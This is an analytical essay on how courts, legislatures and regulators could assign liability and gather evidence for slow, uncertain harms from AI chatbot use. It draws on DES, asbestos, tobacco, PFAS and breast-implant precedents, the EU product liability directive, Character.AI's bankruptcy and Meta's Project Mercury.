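Suppose research shows that years of heavy chatbot use raise the risk of depression from 10 to 12 percent, a relative risk of 1.2. Among 1,000 heavy users, 120 become depressed, and 20 of them would have stayed well without chatbots. Nobody can tell which 20. The probability that chatbots caused any one case is 20 in 120, or 17 percent, so if all 120 sue with only this evidence, they all lose. If each case costs the person $60,000, the companies have caused $1.2 million of harm and pay nothing.

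Courts and legislatures have several rules for closing this gap, most of which they developed for drug and asbestos cases. One of the 120 might be a woman who used three companies' chatbots from 2027 to 2031 and learned in 2032 that she had depression. She doesn't know whether a chatbot caused it or, if one did, which company's it was. Most of the rules deal with only one of these uncertainties.

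### Market-share liability

The best-known rule comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage. Sindell later developed a bladder tumour and precancerous growths. About 200 companies had made DES, and nobody could identify whose pills her mother took.

The court had faced a similar problem in 1948, when two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a shot hit a man in the eye. The court made each hunter pay unless he could prove the shot wasn't his. Both hunters were defendants, but Sindell's appeal involved only five drug companies, and the one responsible might not have been among them.

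The court ruled four to three that she could sue if she named as defendants the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. One company had already proved this by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born. A company with 30 percent of the market would pay 30 percent of every successful claim, which comes to about the same total as paying in full for the injuries its own pills caused.

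The dissenting judges objected that a company would have to pay even when it probably had not caused the plaintiff's injury, and that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share of the market. The Supreme Court of California returned to that question in 1985 and held that a single maker with 10 percent of the market did not have a substantial share.

Market-share liability would do little for the woman who used three chatbots. It determines which companies pay once a plaintiff has shown that the product caused her injury, and she can't show that. She also doesn't need help identifying the companies, because her accounts and chat logs record which chatbots she used.

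Every maker of DES pills used the same formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it did. Chatbots, however, differ in their models and safety filters, and they adapt to each user. Suppose a plaintiff spent 1,000 hours with company A's assistant, 500 with company B's companion app and 500 with company C's assistant. Dividing liability by hours gives 50, 25 and 25 percent. But if an hour with the companion app is four times as risky as an hour with either assistant, the shares should be about 29, 57 and 14 percent. Nobody has measured such differences reliably. National market shares would be an even worse guide than hours, since the maker of a popular assistant would pay for most of the harm done by a small companion app.

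### Liability for increasing a risk

English courts went further for mesothelioma. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the victims had worked for several employers who carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not tell whose fibres had started the cancer. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable.

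In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), Enid Costello had worked in the offices of a steel drum factory, where asbestos raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18 percent above the risk from asbestos in the town's air. This is close to the example of a relative risk of 1.2. The formula based on relative risk gives a probability of only about 15 percent that the factory caused her cancer. The UK Supreme Court still held her employer liable, and under a 2006 law an employer liable for mesothelioma owes the full damages.

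The reasoning is that if every employer could avoid liability by pointing to another source of asbestos, none would pay, and the duty to protect workers would mean little. But the rule may make an employer pay in full for an illness it probably didn't cause.

English judges have therefore kept the exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight after a hospital gave him too much oxygen, but several conditions common in premature babies could also have caused the loss. The House of Lords held that adding one more possible cause did not prove causation, and it did not overrule that decision in *Fairchild*. The woman's case looks more like the baby's, because loneliness, family history and losing a job can all cause depression, and they work differently from a chatbot. If a court applied *Fairchild* to her, she might collect her full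 damages from whichever of the three companies had money.

### Damages in proportion to probability

Another answer is to give up all-or-nothing awards. If there is a 17 percent chance that chatbots caused her depression, the companies pay 17 percent of her losses. The table compares this with the other rules for the same 1,000 users:

| Rule | Who receives money | Amount each | Companies' total cost |
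|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Full damages for increasing the risk | 120 people with depression | $60,000 | $7.2 million |
| Damages in proportion to probability | 120 people with depression | $10,000 | $1.2 million |
| Payment for the added risk itself | All 1,000 users | $1,200 | $1.2 million |

Only the last two rules make the companies pay for the harm they caused and no more. Under the last one, the companies pay people before anyone knows who will fall ill, which courts rarely allow because most of those people never suffer an injury.

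Proportional damages can also reduce what a plaintiff gets. In 2006 the Dutch Supreme Court considered the case of a smoker with lung cancer whose employer had exposed him to asbestos. An expert put the probability that asbestos was the cause at 55 percent, and the court made the employer pay 55 percent of the damages. Under the usual US standard he could have recovered full damages.

Courts in some US states award damages for the loss of a chance, mostly against doctors. In a 1983 case in Washington state, a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. He would probably have died within five years even with a timely diagnosis, but the court let his family's claim go ahead. These courts often award a share of the damages equal to the lost chance, which would be 14 percent in this case. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in 2005.

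Compensation for a lost chance of recovery could suit someone whom a chatbot talked out of seeing a doctor. If prompt treatment would have given her a 60 percent chance of recovery and the delay cut it to 45 percent, she would have lost 15 percentage points. But doctors have a duty to protect their patients' chances of recovery, and it is unclear whether a chatbot company has a similar duty to its users. This approach also requires good estimates of the chance of recovery with and without the delay.

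### Monitoring, public nuisance and compensation funds

Three other approaches do not require proof of what caused each person's illness. One is medical monitoring, in which a company pays to test people it exposed who are not yet ill. Sindell asked for this too, requesting free clinics for women whose mothers had taken DES. The argument is that the exposure made the tests necessary, so their cost is a loss the person has already suffered.

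Courts disagree about claims for the cost of medical monitoring. California's highest court accepted them in principle in 1993, while the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for monitoring to a railway worker exposed to asbestos in 1997. For chatbots, a depression questionnaire would be cheap, and regular results from thousands of users would also help researchers. But doctors already have good reason to screen adults for depression, and a rise in risk from 10 to 12 percent hardly changes that, so the woman would have trouble showing that chatbots had made the screening necessary.

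Governments can sue for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as public health. The government seeks money to deal with the overall problem, so it matters less that nobody can identify the 20 extra patients. Local governments in California used this theory against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. Other courts see the theory as a way around the limits of product liability law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that public nuisance did not cover the sale of lawful products. A successful claim over chatbots might pay for counselling services the woman could use, but it wouldn't compensate her directly.

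No-fault compensation funds pay people without a finding that anyone did wrong. A tax on each dose funds the US vaccine injury programme, which began in 1988. The programme's table lists certain injuries and how soon they must appear after vaccination. Someone who meets those conditions doesn't have to prove causation, although the government can still show that something else was responsible.

This works well for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that must appear within four hours of the vaccination. Depression after five years of chatbot use has no such pattern, so a fund would have to admit all 120 people or none. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost $1,200 per user, or $20 a month over the five years. The woman would not have to sue three companies, but the government would still need sound evidence of the relative risk to set the levy, and evidence about each company to divide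 it fairly.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software. It applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Each member state has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

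A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning. A better version released later doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a company could replace a flattering model with a less flattering one without admitting a defect.

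Compensable injuries under the European Union's directive include "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, describe this as certified harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Depression and psychosis should qualify, but a lost skill or a changed opinion would not unless it led to other damage the directive covers.

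Under the recitals, AI software is a product even when people use it over the internet, but information is not. A company might argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is information, like a passage in an e-book. The claimant would answer that the defect is in the software that produced the reply. The claimant's reading seems better, since the recitals expressly treat AI providers as manufacturers, but courts have not yet decided the question.

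Courts must presume certain facts, though the company can try to disprove them:

- **A defect**, if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Causation**, if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- **Either or both**, if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

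The last of these could help people who say an AI system harmed them. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works. But the directive doesn't define "likely". The recitals contrast it with the "high degree of probability" that national courts often require, so it could mean more than 50 percent or something lower. At 17 percent, the woman would fail a 50 percent threshold and might fail a lower one.

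The probability that a defect caused her depression is lower still if only part of the chatbot's added risk comes from the defect. Suppose that 10 percent of people become depressed without chatbots, 11 percent with a well-designed one and 12 percent with a defective one. The defect then accounts for only one in 12 cases of depression among users of the defective chatbot, or about 8 percent. Existing studies of chatbot use provide little evidence about the difference in risk between well-designed and defective chatbots.

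The disclosure rules may help her more. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, which could include safety tests or complaints from other users. The recitals also cover documents that a company would have to compile to meet the request. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the companies can ask for her evidence too, which might include medical records. If a company refuses to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes a defect, but she still has to establish causation.

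If she succeeds against all three companies for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any one of them. A company can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This defence seems to suit slow harms, which researchers may take years to discover, but only until the evidence appears. A company keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so it can't rely on what scientists knew at launch if it kept running the chatbot after that point. Member states may also restrict the defence.

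### How long people have to sue

Under the directive, a claimant must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if she could not sue in time because an injury was slow to appear. If one of the three chatbots was launched in 2027 and its harm could not be detected until 2040, the outer limit would be 2052.

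Even 25 years would be too short for most cases of mesothelioma. The limit runs from the product's launch, not from when a person first used it. However, a substantial modification starts a new period, and according to the recitals, such modifications can include a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. Unless other safety rules define the term, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A company that plans for frequent model changes could therefore argue that those changes don't start a new period.

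In the United States, each state sets its own time limits for injury claims. California generally allows two years. Under the discovery rule, the period starts when the person suspects, or should suspect, that someone's wrongdoing caused the injury. For children, the period usually doesn't start until they turn 18.

The time limit for suing can start when a claimant suspects wrongdoing, long before she has enough evidence to win. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman had suspected by 1978 that the makers of DES had wronged her, but she couldn't identify which company made her mother's pills. She sued in 1981, after the *Sindell* decision had removed that obstacle. California's highest court ruled that she was too late, because the limit was then one year and not knowing the manufacturer didn't extend it. Under the EU directive, by contrast, the three-year period doesn't start until the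 claimant knows or should know which company is responsible.

Someone who suspects today that a chatbot has harmed her faces a similar problem. A judge may find the evidence on general causation too weak if she sues now, but the deadline to sue may pass while she waits for better studies. Some states also have a statute of repose, which bars claims a fixed period after the sale, even if no one could have discovered the harm by then. Tennessee's limit for product claims is generally ten years after the first purchase, with exceptions for asbestos and silicone breast implants.

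### When the company no longer exists

A long time limit for suing does little to help claimants if the defendant cannot pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, about four years after it opened its chatbots to the public. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that families had sued the company over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers.

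Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It also blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the case doesn't show that liability alone can bankrupt such a company.

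Character.ai plans to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. As of 5 December, the sales still needed court approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

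Suppose a boy used the service heavily in 2024, at age 15, and in 2034 develops an illness that researchers have by then linked to companion chatbots. The proceeds of the sale will probably have gone to other creditors. US courts have sometimes let people sue a buyer when they had no proper chance to take part in the bankruptcy, but he can't count on that. The buyer also won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects their privacy, but he may have no record of his chats to use as evidence unless he exported them or someone else preserves a copy.

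One way to provide for such people is a trust. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, which went bankrupt in 1982, set one up to pay both existing and future victims. Congress later created a procedure for similar trusts, but only for asbestos. The Manville trust has had so many claims that for years it has paid less than a tenth of their agreed value. The EU directive lets member states set up schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. Compulsory insurance or a levy collected while companies are still solvent would be more reliable, since it wouldn't depend on how much money a failed company had left.

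### Overdeterrence and payments to people who were not harmed

Liability can discourage useful products. The dissent in *Sindell* warned that companies would hold back new drugs, and similar concerns apply to AI. Suppose a chatbot gives the 1,000 users $3 million in benefits and causes the $1.2 million in harm. A rule that made its maker pay $7.2 million could drive it off the market, even though people are better off with it. If the benefits were worth only $500,000, a rule that let the maker pay nothing would leave a harmful product on sale. Proportional damages would give the company the right incentive in both cases.

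That is true only if the estimated relative risk is right. A hidden confounder could explain a relative risk as low as 1.2, and the companies would then pay $1.2 million for harm they didn't cause. The case for proportional damages is therefore much stronger once several kinds of study agree, which they don't yet for chatbots and depression.

European politicians disagree about how much liability AI companies should face. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules that treat AI companies like other manufacturers. Centre-right members reply that the AI Act already regulates the industry. But safety regulation doesn't compensate people who become ill, because any fines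 go to the regulator.

Even an accurate proportional rule would pay many people whom chatbots did not harm. Of the $1.2 million, $1 million would go to the 100 people who would have become depressed anyway. The 20 whom chatbots did harm would share $200,000, although they lost $1.2 million. Defenders of the rule can answer that nobody can identify the 20, who would get nothing under the usual rule. Legal costs are a more practical obstacle. Expert testimony would cost more than a $10,000 claim would pay, so proportional damages would probably have to come through a group lawsuit or a fund.

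Users whose chat logs show that the system more likely than not caused their harm would receive full compensation under the usual rule, but far too little if payment were based only on the average risk.

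## Why acknowledgment comes late, and what could shorten the delay

Proportional damages, levies and compensation funds all depend on a sound estimate of the relative risk. For several past hazards, researchers took decades to produce that estimate, and governments and manufacturers took decades more to accept it. The delay in producing the estimate and the delay in acting on it have partly different causes.

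### Asbestos, tobacco and PFAS

| | First warning | Strong evidence | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, UK | 1898 | 1930 for asbestosis, 1955 for lung cancer | Dust rules in 1931, full ban in 1999 |
| Tobacco, US | 1939 (in Germany) | 1950 | Surgeon General's report in 1964 |
| PFAS, US | About 1961 (inside a company) | 2012 | Limits for drinking water in 2024 |

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines how governments responded to hazards. Its chapter *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story. Official inquiries in 1912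 and 1917 found too little evidence to act, although by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

In 1930 a British government study of 363 asbestos workers found asbestosis in 66 percent of those employed for 20 years or more and in none of those employed for less than four. Dust rules followed in 1931, but the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Britain took another 30 years to compensate workers for the cancer, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Germany had started in 1943, so the state of the science can't explain all of the British delay. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not announce a ban on ongoing uses until March 2024, as Scientific American's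 *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* reports.

With tobacco, the science moved faster. The German doctor Franz Müller linked heavy smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and large British and American studies provided strong evidence in 1950. In January 1954, US tobacco companies ran advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, stressing the lack of proof and promising to pay for research. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, publicly acknowledged the medical consensus in 1999.

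PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals in products such as raincoats and food packaging. According to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont realised around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed this and later evidence. Much of it came out through a lawsuit that a West Virginia cattle farmer filed in 1999. By 2012 a panel of epidemiologists had linked one of the chemicals to six diseases. With PFAS, unlike tobacco, most of the delay therefore came before outsiders had the evidence.

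### Which causes of delay apply to AI

Some of the delay is latency, the time between exposure and harm, which nobody can shorten. Lung cancer from asbestos took 20 to 25 years to appear. Factories became less dusty in the meantime, so when evidence of harm arrived, manufacturers could say that conditions had since improved. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In 1964 researchers suggested that the danger at a Turner Brothers factory might be over, although few workers had yet spent 20 years in the cleaner conditions.

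AI companies change their products faster than researchers can study the slow harms those products may cause. Suppose a harm takes three years to appear, a study takes another year to finish, and the company releases a new model every six months. By the time the results come out, the company has released eight newer models. It can truthfully say that it no longer offers the model in the study, but that doesn't make the current one safe. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying features that persist across versions, such as a tendency to agree with users.

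Survivors can also give false reassurance. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who still came to the annual party, which left out the people who had died. Satisfied users who have used a chatbot for three years are similarly weak evidence that it is safe, because anyone it harmed may have stopped using it.

Missing exposure records slowed asbestos research. In South Africa, doctors toured the mining areas, asked the families and colleagues of mesothelioma patients where the patients had lived and worked, and traced asbestos exposure in all but two of 47 cases. When a manufacturer refused the American doctor Irving Selikoff access to its records, he used a trade union's and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure. Chatbot use leaves far better records, but the companies hold them,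 and no union has a list of users that researchers could turn to instead. Parikh and colleagues point out that governments require companies to report data on drugs and pollution, while AI companies' usage data remain proprietary. Lack of access to exposure records may therefore delay research on AI more than it delayed research on asbestos.

It is hard for outsiders to check a manufacturer's account of what it knew. In 1938, the chairman of Turner & Newall, Turner Brothers' parent company, told shareholders that the directors had learned of the danger of asbestos only in "comparatively recent years", according to *Thirty years on the asbestos frontline* by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group. But a coroner had held an inquest into the death of an asbestos worker in Turner Brothers' home town in 1924.

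Tobacco companies also campaigned to spread doubt that smoking causes cancer. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. The campaign was dishonest because the companies' own scientists had largely accepted the link. Doubt about whether chatbots cause depression is reasonable today because the evidence is weak, and a company that points out a study's flaws isn't necessarily copying the tobacco industry. Outsiders usually need internal documents to tell whether a company's doubt is honest.

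Dependence on a product makes people reluctant to restrict it. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered, because it protected buildings from fire and was used in brake linings. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s. A chatbot is easier to fix than a building full of asbestos, because the company can change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. Deskilling would be an exception, because the harm itself would make people slower to act on it. If doctors could no longer find growths without AI, their hospital couldn't simply switch it off.

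Officials may also demand certainty before they act. The forever-chemicals essay describes how a 1983 report from the US National Academy of Sciences tried to address this by having scientists estimate the size of a risk and how sure they are, and officials then decide openly how to respond. That lets a government take a cheap precaution against a possible harm without claiming that it has been proved. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that ever finer measurement could become a permanent excuse for delay.

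### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happens when people stop using Facebook. The study became public in November 2025 through an unredacted court filing by lawyers for US school districts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

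According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

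Meta says it stopped Mercury because the method was flawed. LegalReader quotes its spokesman, Andy Stone, as saying that Mercury was a pilot for a larger study, designed to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after quitting because they expected to. Stone said the pilot failed to overcome them, so the larger study didn't go ahead. Fast Company reports that he attributed the company's disappointment to this failure, not to the findings.

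The objection is valid. People who leave Facebook know they have left, so their expectations could affect the results, and the trial that paid people to give up AI assistants for two weeks has the same weakness. But expectation effects are a reason to publish with a warning, or to add measures that depend less on expectations, such as sleep recorded by a device. The finding was also plausible. In the same year, independent economists published a four-week trial in which people paid to leave Facebook became slightly happier.

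Mercury lasted only a week, so it is weak evidence about slow harm. It is stronger evidence about who controls research, but the public account of it came from quotations that the plaintiffs had chosen. The underlying documents weren't public in November 2025, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, objecting that the plaintiffs wanted to unseal too much.

More came out at trials in August 2026. *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears* (Yuan, 2026) reports that a former Meta researcher accused the company of suppressing and interfering with research on users. Jurors in California saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting critical information about teenagers' safety (MLex, 2026). Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* covers Meta's side, including a senior data analyst's testimony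 that the company shouldn't release its user research because a famous leak had shown how easily others could misrepresent it.

The states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, according to the privacy group EPIC. This gives companies a reason not to study whether their products do harm, since the findings may become evidence for people who later sue them. AI companies have published some of their findings, including OpenAI's weekly figures on users in distress, and OpenAI worked with university researchers on the four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. But companies can stop publishing such findings, because they do it voluntarily.

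### Two alarms that were mostly false

Bendectin was a pill for morning sickness that went on sale in the United States in 1956. About 30 million women took it. In the late 1970s families began to sue, claiming that it had caused birth defects, and in 1983 the manufacturer withdrew it, citing the cost of lawsuits and insurance. In *Daubert*, a Bendectin case that went to the Supreme Court, the company's expert could point to more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects.

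Birth defects did not become rarer after the withdrawal, and US hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose. Women could still buy the two ingredients separately, but many doctors were wary of prescribing anything. In 2013, 30 years after the original left the market, the FDA approved the same combination under another name.

The false alarm may also have hurt later plaintiffs with better claims. Brown cites the argument that Bendectin was unusual because researchers had studied it so thoroughly. Courts then expected similar studies of other substances, including many that nobody had studied.

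Silicone breast implants are a less clear case. The FDA restricted them to clinical trials in 1992 because manufacturers had not shown that they were safe. Thousands of women sued, many of them blaming implants for autoimmune diseases. In 1994, a Mayo Clinic study found no increase in such diseases among women with implants, but Dow Corning, one of the manufacturers being sued, still filed for bankruptcy in 1995. The Institute of Medicine found no good evidence in 1999 that implants caused these diseases, and the FDA let silicone implants back on general sale in 2006.

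The error cost manufacturers billions of dollars and frightened many women with implants, some of whom had them removed. But the implants often ruptured or hardened, and in 2011 the FDA reported a possible link to a rare lymphoma. Researchers later traced the lymphoma mainly to textured implants. The FDA was right in 1992 that the manufacturers had too little evidence of safety, even though the diseases in most of the lawsuits turned out to be unrelated to the implants.

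Lists of disasters and lists of false alarms do not show how often early warnings are right. The European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons from early warnings* volume (2001) chose hazards that had turned out to be real. A chapter in the second volume (2013) examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged only four to be actual false alarms. This suggests that false alarms are less common than critics of precaution think, but the test was strict because unresolved cases did not count as false.

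### Two errors with unequal costs

A government that restricts a harmless product destroys its benefits, and one that leaves a harmful product alone lets people get hurt. Let $p$ be the probability that the harm is real, $H$ the net harm that a restriction would prevent if it is, and $B$ the benefit that the restriction would destroy if it isn't. The restriction has the lower expected cost when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)B$, or

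$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

The table applies this to two invented measures for companion chatbots:

| | Benefit lost if there is no harm | Harm prevented if there is | Worth doing if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for under-18s | $10 million | $30 million | 25% |
| Less flattering replies | $1 million | $15 million | 6% |

If the probability is 20 percent, the government should require chatbots to give less flattering replies but should not impose the ban. People who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree about the ban if they value a lonely teenager's comfort differently. Lost benefits are easy to overlook because a teenager who would have found a chatbot helpful never learns what she missed.

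The same figures can be used to estimate what a study would be worth. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the expected cost is $8 million for the ban and $6 million for doing nothing. If the $30 million of harm would build up evenly over ten years, and a one-year study would give the right answer, waiting for the study would have an expected cost of 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000. The study would therefore be worth up to $6 million minus $600,000, or $5.4 million. If it took five years, it would be worth at most $3 million.

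Waiting can do great harm. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate, made for Greenpeace Netherlands, that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. They argue that scientists guard too strongly against false positives and so produce too many false negatives. That seems right for a product that causes a fatal cancer and has available substitutes. It is less obvious for chatbots, which may relieve depression in some people while causing it in others.

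Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, considered this choice in August 2026. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) accepts that there is little evidence of population-wide causal effects, but recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm. It concludes that, for social media, voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and a lack of public data delayed action. Its proposals include targeting design features, requiring companies to disclose more, and reviewing each law's effects once it is in force. Such reviews are most useful if the law can still change in response, so expiry dates would help.

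### Measuring before everyone is exposed

A baseline survey records people's mood, skills or beliefs before a product reaches them. It is cheap and needs little private information, but it can't be done once people are using the product. JCOTS cites surveys in which about half of American adults and 64 percent of teenagers used chatbots, so it is mostly too late for a clean baseline in those groups. One is still possible for young children, for professions that have yet to adopt a tool, and for products that have not launched. Parikh and colleagues suggest adding questions about AI to existing health surveys, which would cost little. The US government's 2026 questionnaire on chatbots and anxiety is a start, although it will describe a population that already uses chatbots.

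An exposure registry follows a list of exposed people for years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, New York enrolled about 71,000 people who had been near the World Trade Center and has tracked their health since. Parikh and colleagues want registries for AI. The main drawback would be the risk to privacy. A file that linked people's medical records to what they had confided in a chatbot would attract thieves and worry participants. Storing only hours of use, the model and the broad purpose would reduce that risk, but researchers would lose the record of what the chatbot wrote. A registry would also need people with little or no exposure for comparison.

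A company could create a comparison group by launching a new feature, such as memory of past conversations, to a random selection of users first. It could survey the well-being of both groups before and after the launch. Software companies already run comparisons like this to see which version of a product people use more. Detecting a rise in the yearly rate of depression from 5.0 to 5.1 percent would take about 750,000 people per group, fewer than one in 1,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025.

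When a company delays a feature for some users so that it can compare them with those who already have it, the users who wait lose whatever benefit the feature brings. If everyone gets it after six months, a harm that takes three years to appear will emerge when there is no comparison group left. Keeping a small group on the old version for years would solve this, but the company would have to maintain an outdated model that might be less safe. It should also ask for consent, and many people would decline or use a rival's product.

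### Access to company data

Meta (2026) says that under its August 2026 settlement with the states, it will share data from consenting users with a new independent foundation for research on teenagers' well-being, and that an auditor will check its compliance every year for five years. Consent protects privacy, but the users who agree may differ from those who don't. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can see raw data and internal documents. However, a researcher quoted in the article expects the audit reports to stay confidential, in which case parents and most scientists would learn little from them.

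The settlement also creates a privacy problem. To apply its limits to teenagers, Meta has to work out which users are teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted by CyberInsider, objects that this means collecting more personal information from users of all ages. Any study or rule that treats minors separately has the same problem.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data without waiting for a settlement. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being. They must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data safe, and a national regulator decides on each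 request. Companies can ask for changes if a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025.

The Act's categories don't fit chatbots well. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, but conversations with a chatbot are private. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But that category might not cover conversations in which the chatbot never searches, such as a teenager's conversation about loneliness. The Act applies more easily to a chatbot built into a large social network, because it already covers the network.

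Even researchers with full access to usage data would have to combine it with surveys or health records, because it leaves out non-users and seldom shows whether a user later became ill.

### Compulsory follow-up

Regulators can make a long study a condition of selling a product, but this achieves little if the company has no strong reason to keep participants in the study. When the FDA let silicone breast implants back on general sale in 2006, it required each of the two manufacturers to follow about 40,000 women for ten years. By 2011, one manufacturer had three-year results for only about a fifth of the women in its study.

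The PFAS litigation produced a better model. To settle a class action in West Virginia and Ohio, DuPont agreed to pay for a health study of people who had drunk contaminated water. Nearly 70,000 residents were paid $400 each to give blood samples and answer questionnaires. A panel of three epidemiologists accepted by both sides spent about seven years on the evidence. If the panel found a probable link to a disease, DuPont could not dispute general causation, and if it found none, residents gave up their claims for that disease. Both sides therefore had reason to want the study done well. However, people who were already ill had to wait for the panel's findings before pressing their injury claims.

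A settlement with a chatbot company could use the same arrangement. Chat logs would measure exposure better than any blood test, and payment would help keep people in the study. Finding a comparison group would be harder than it was for drinking water, where people in other districts had much lower exposure. The panel would also be looking for a small increase in a common illness, and after seven years it might still be unable to tell whether the chatbot had caused one. The two sides would therefore need to agree at the start which of them an inconclusive result would count against.
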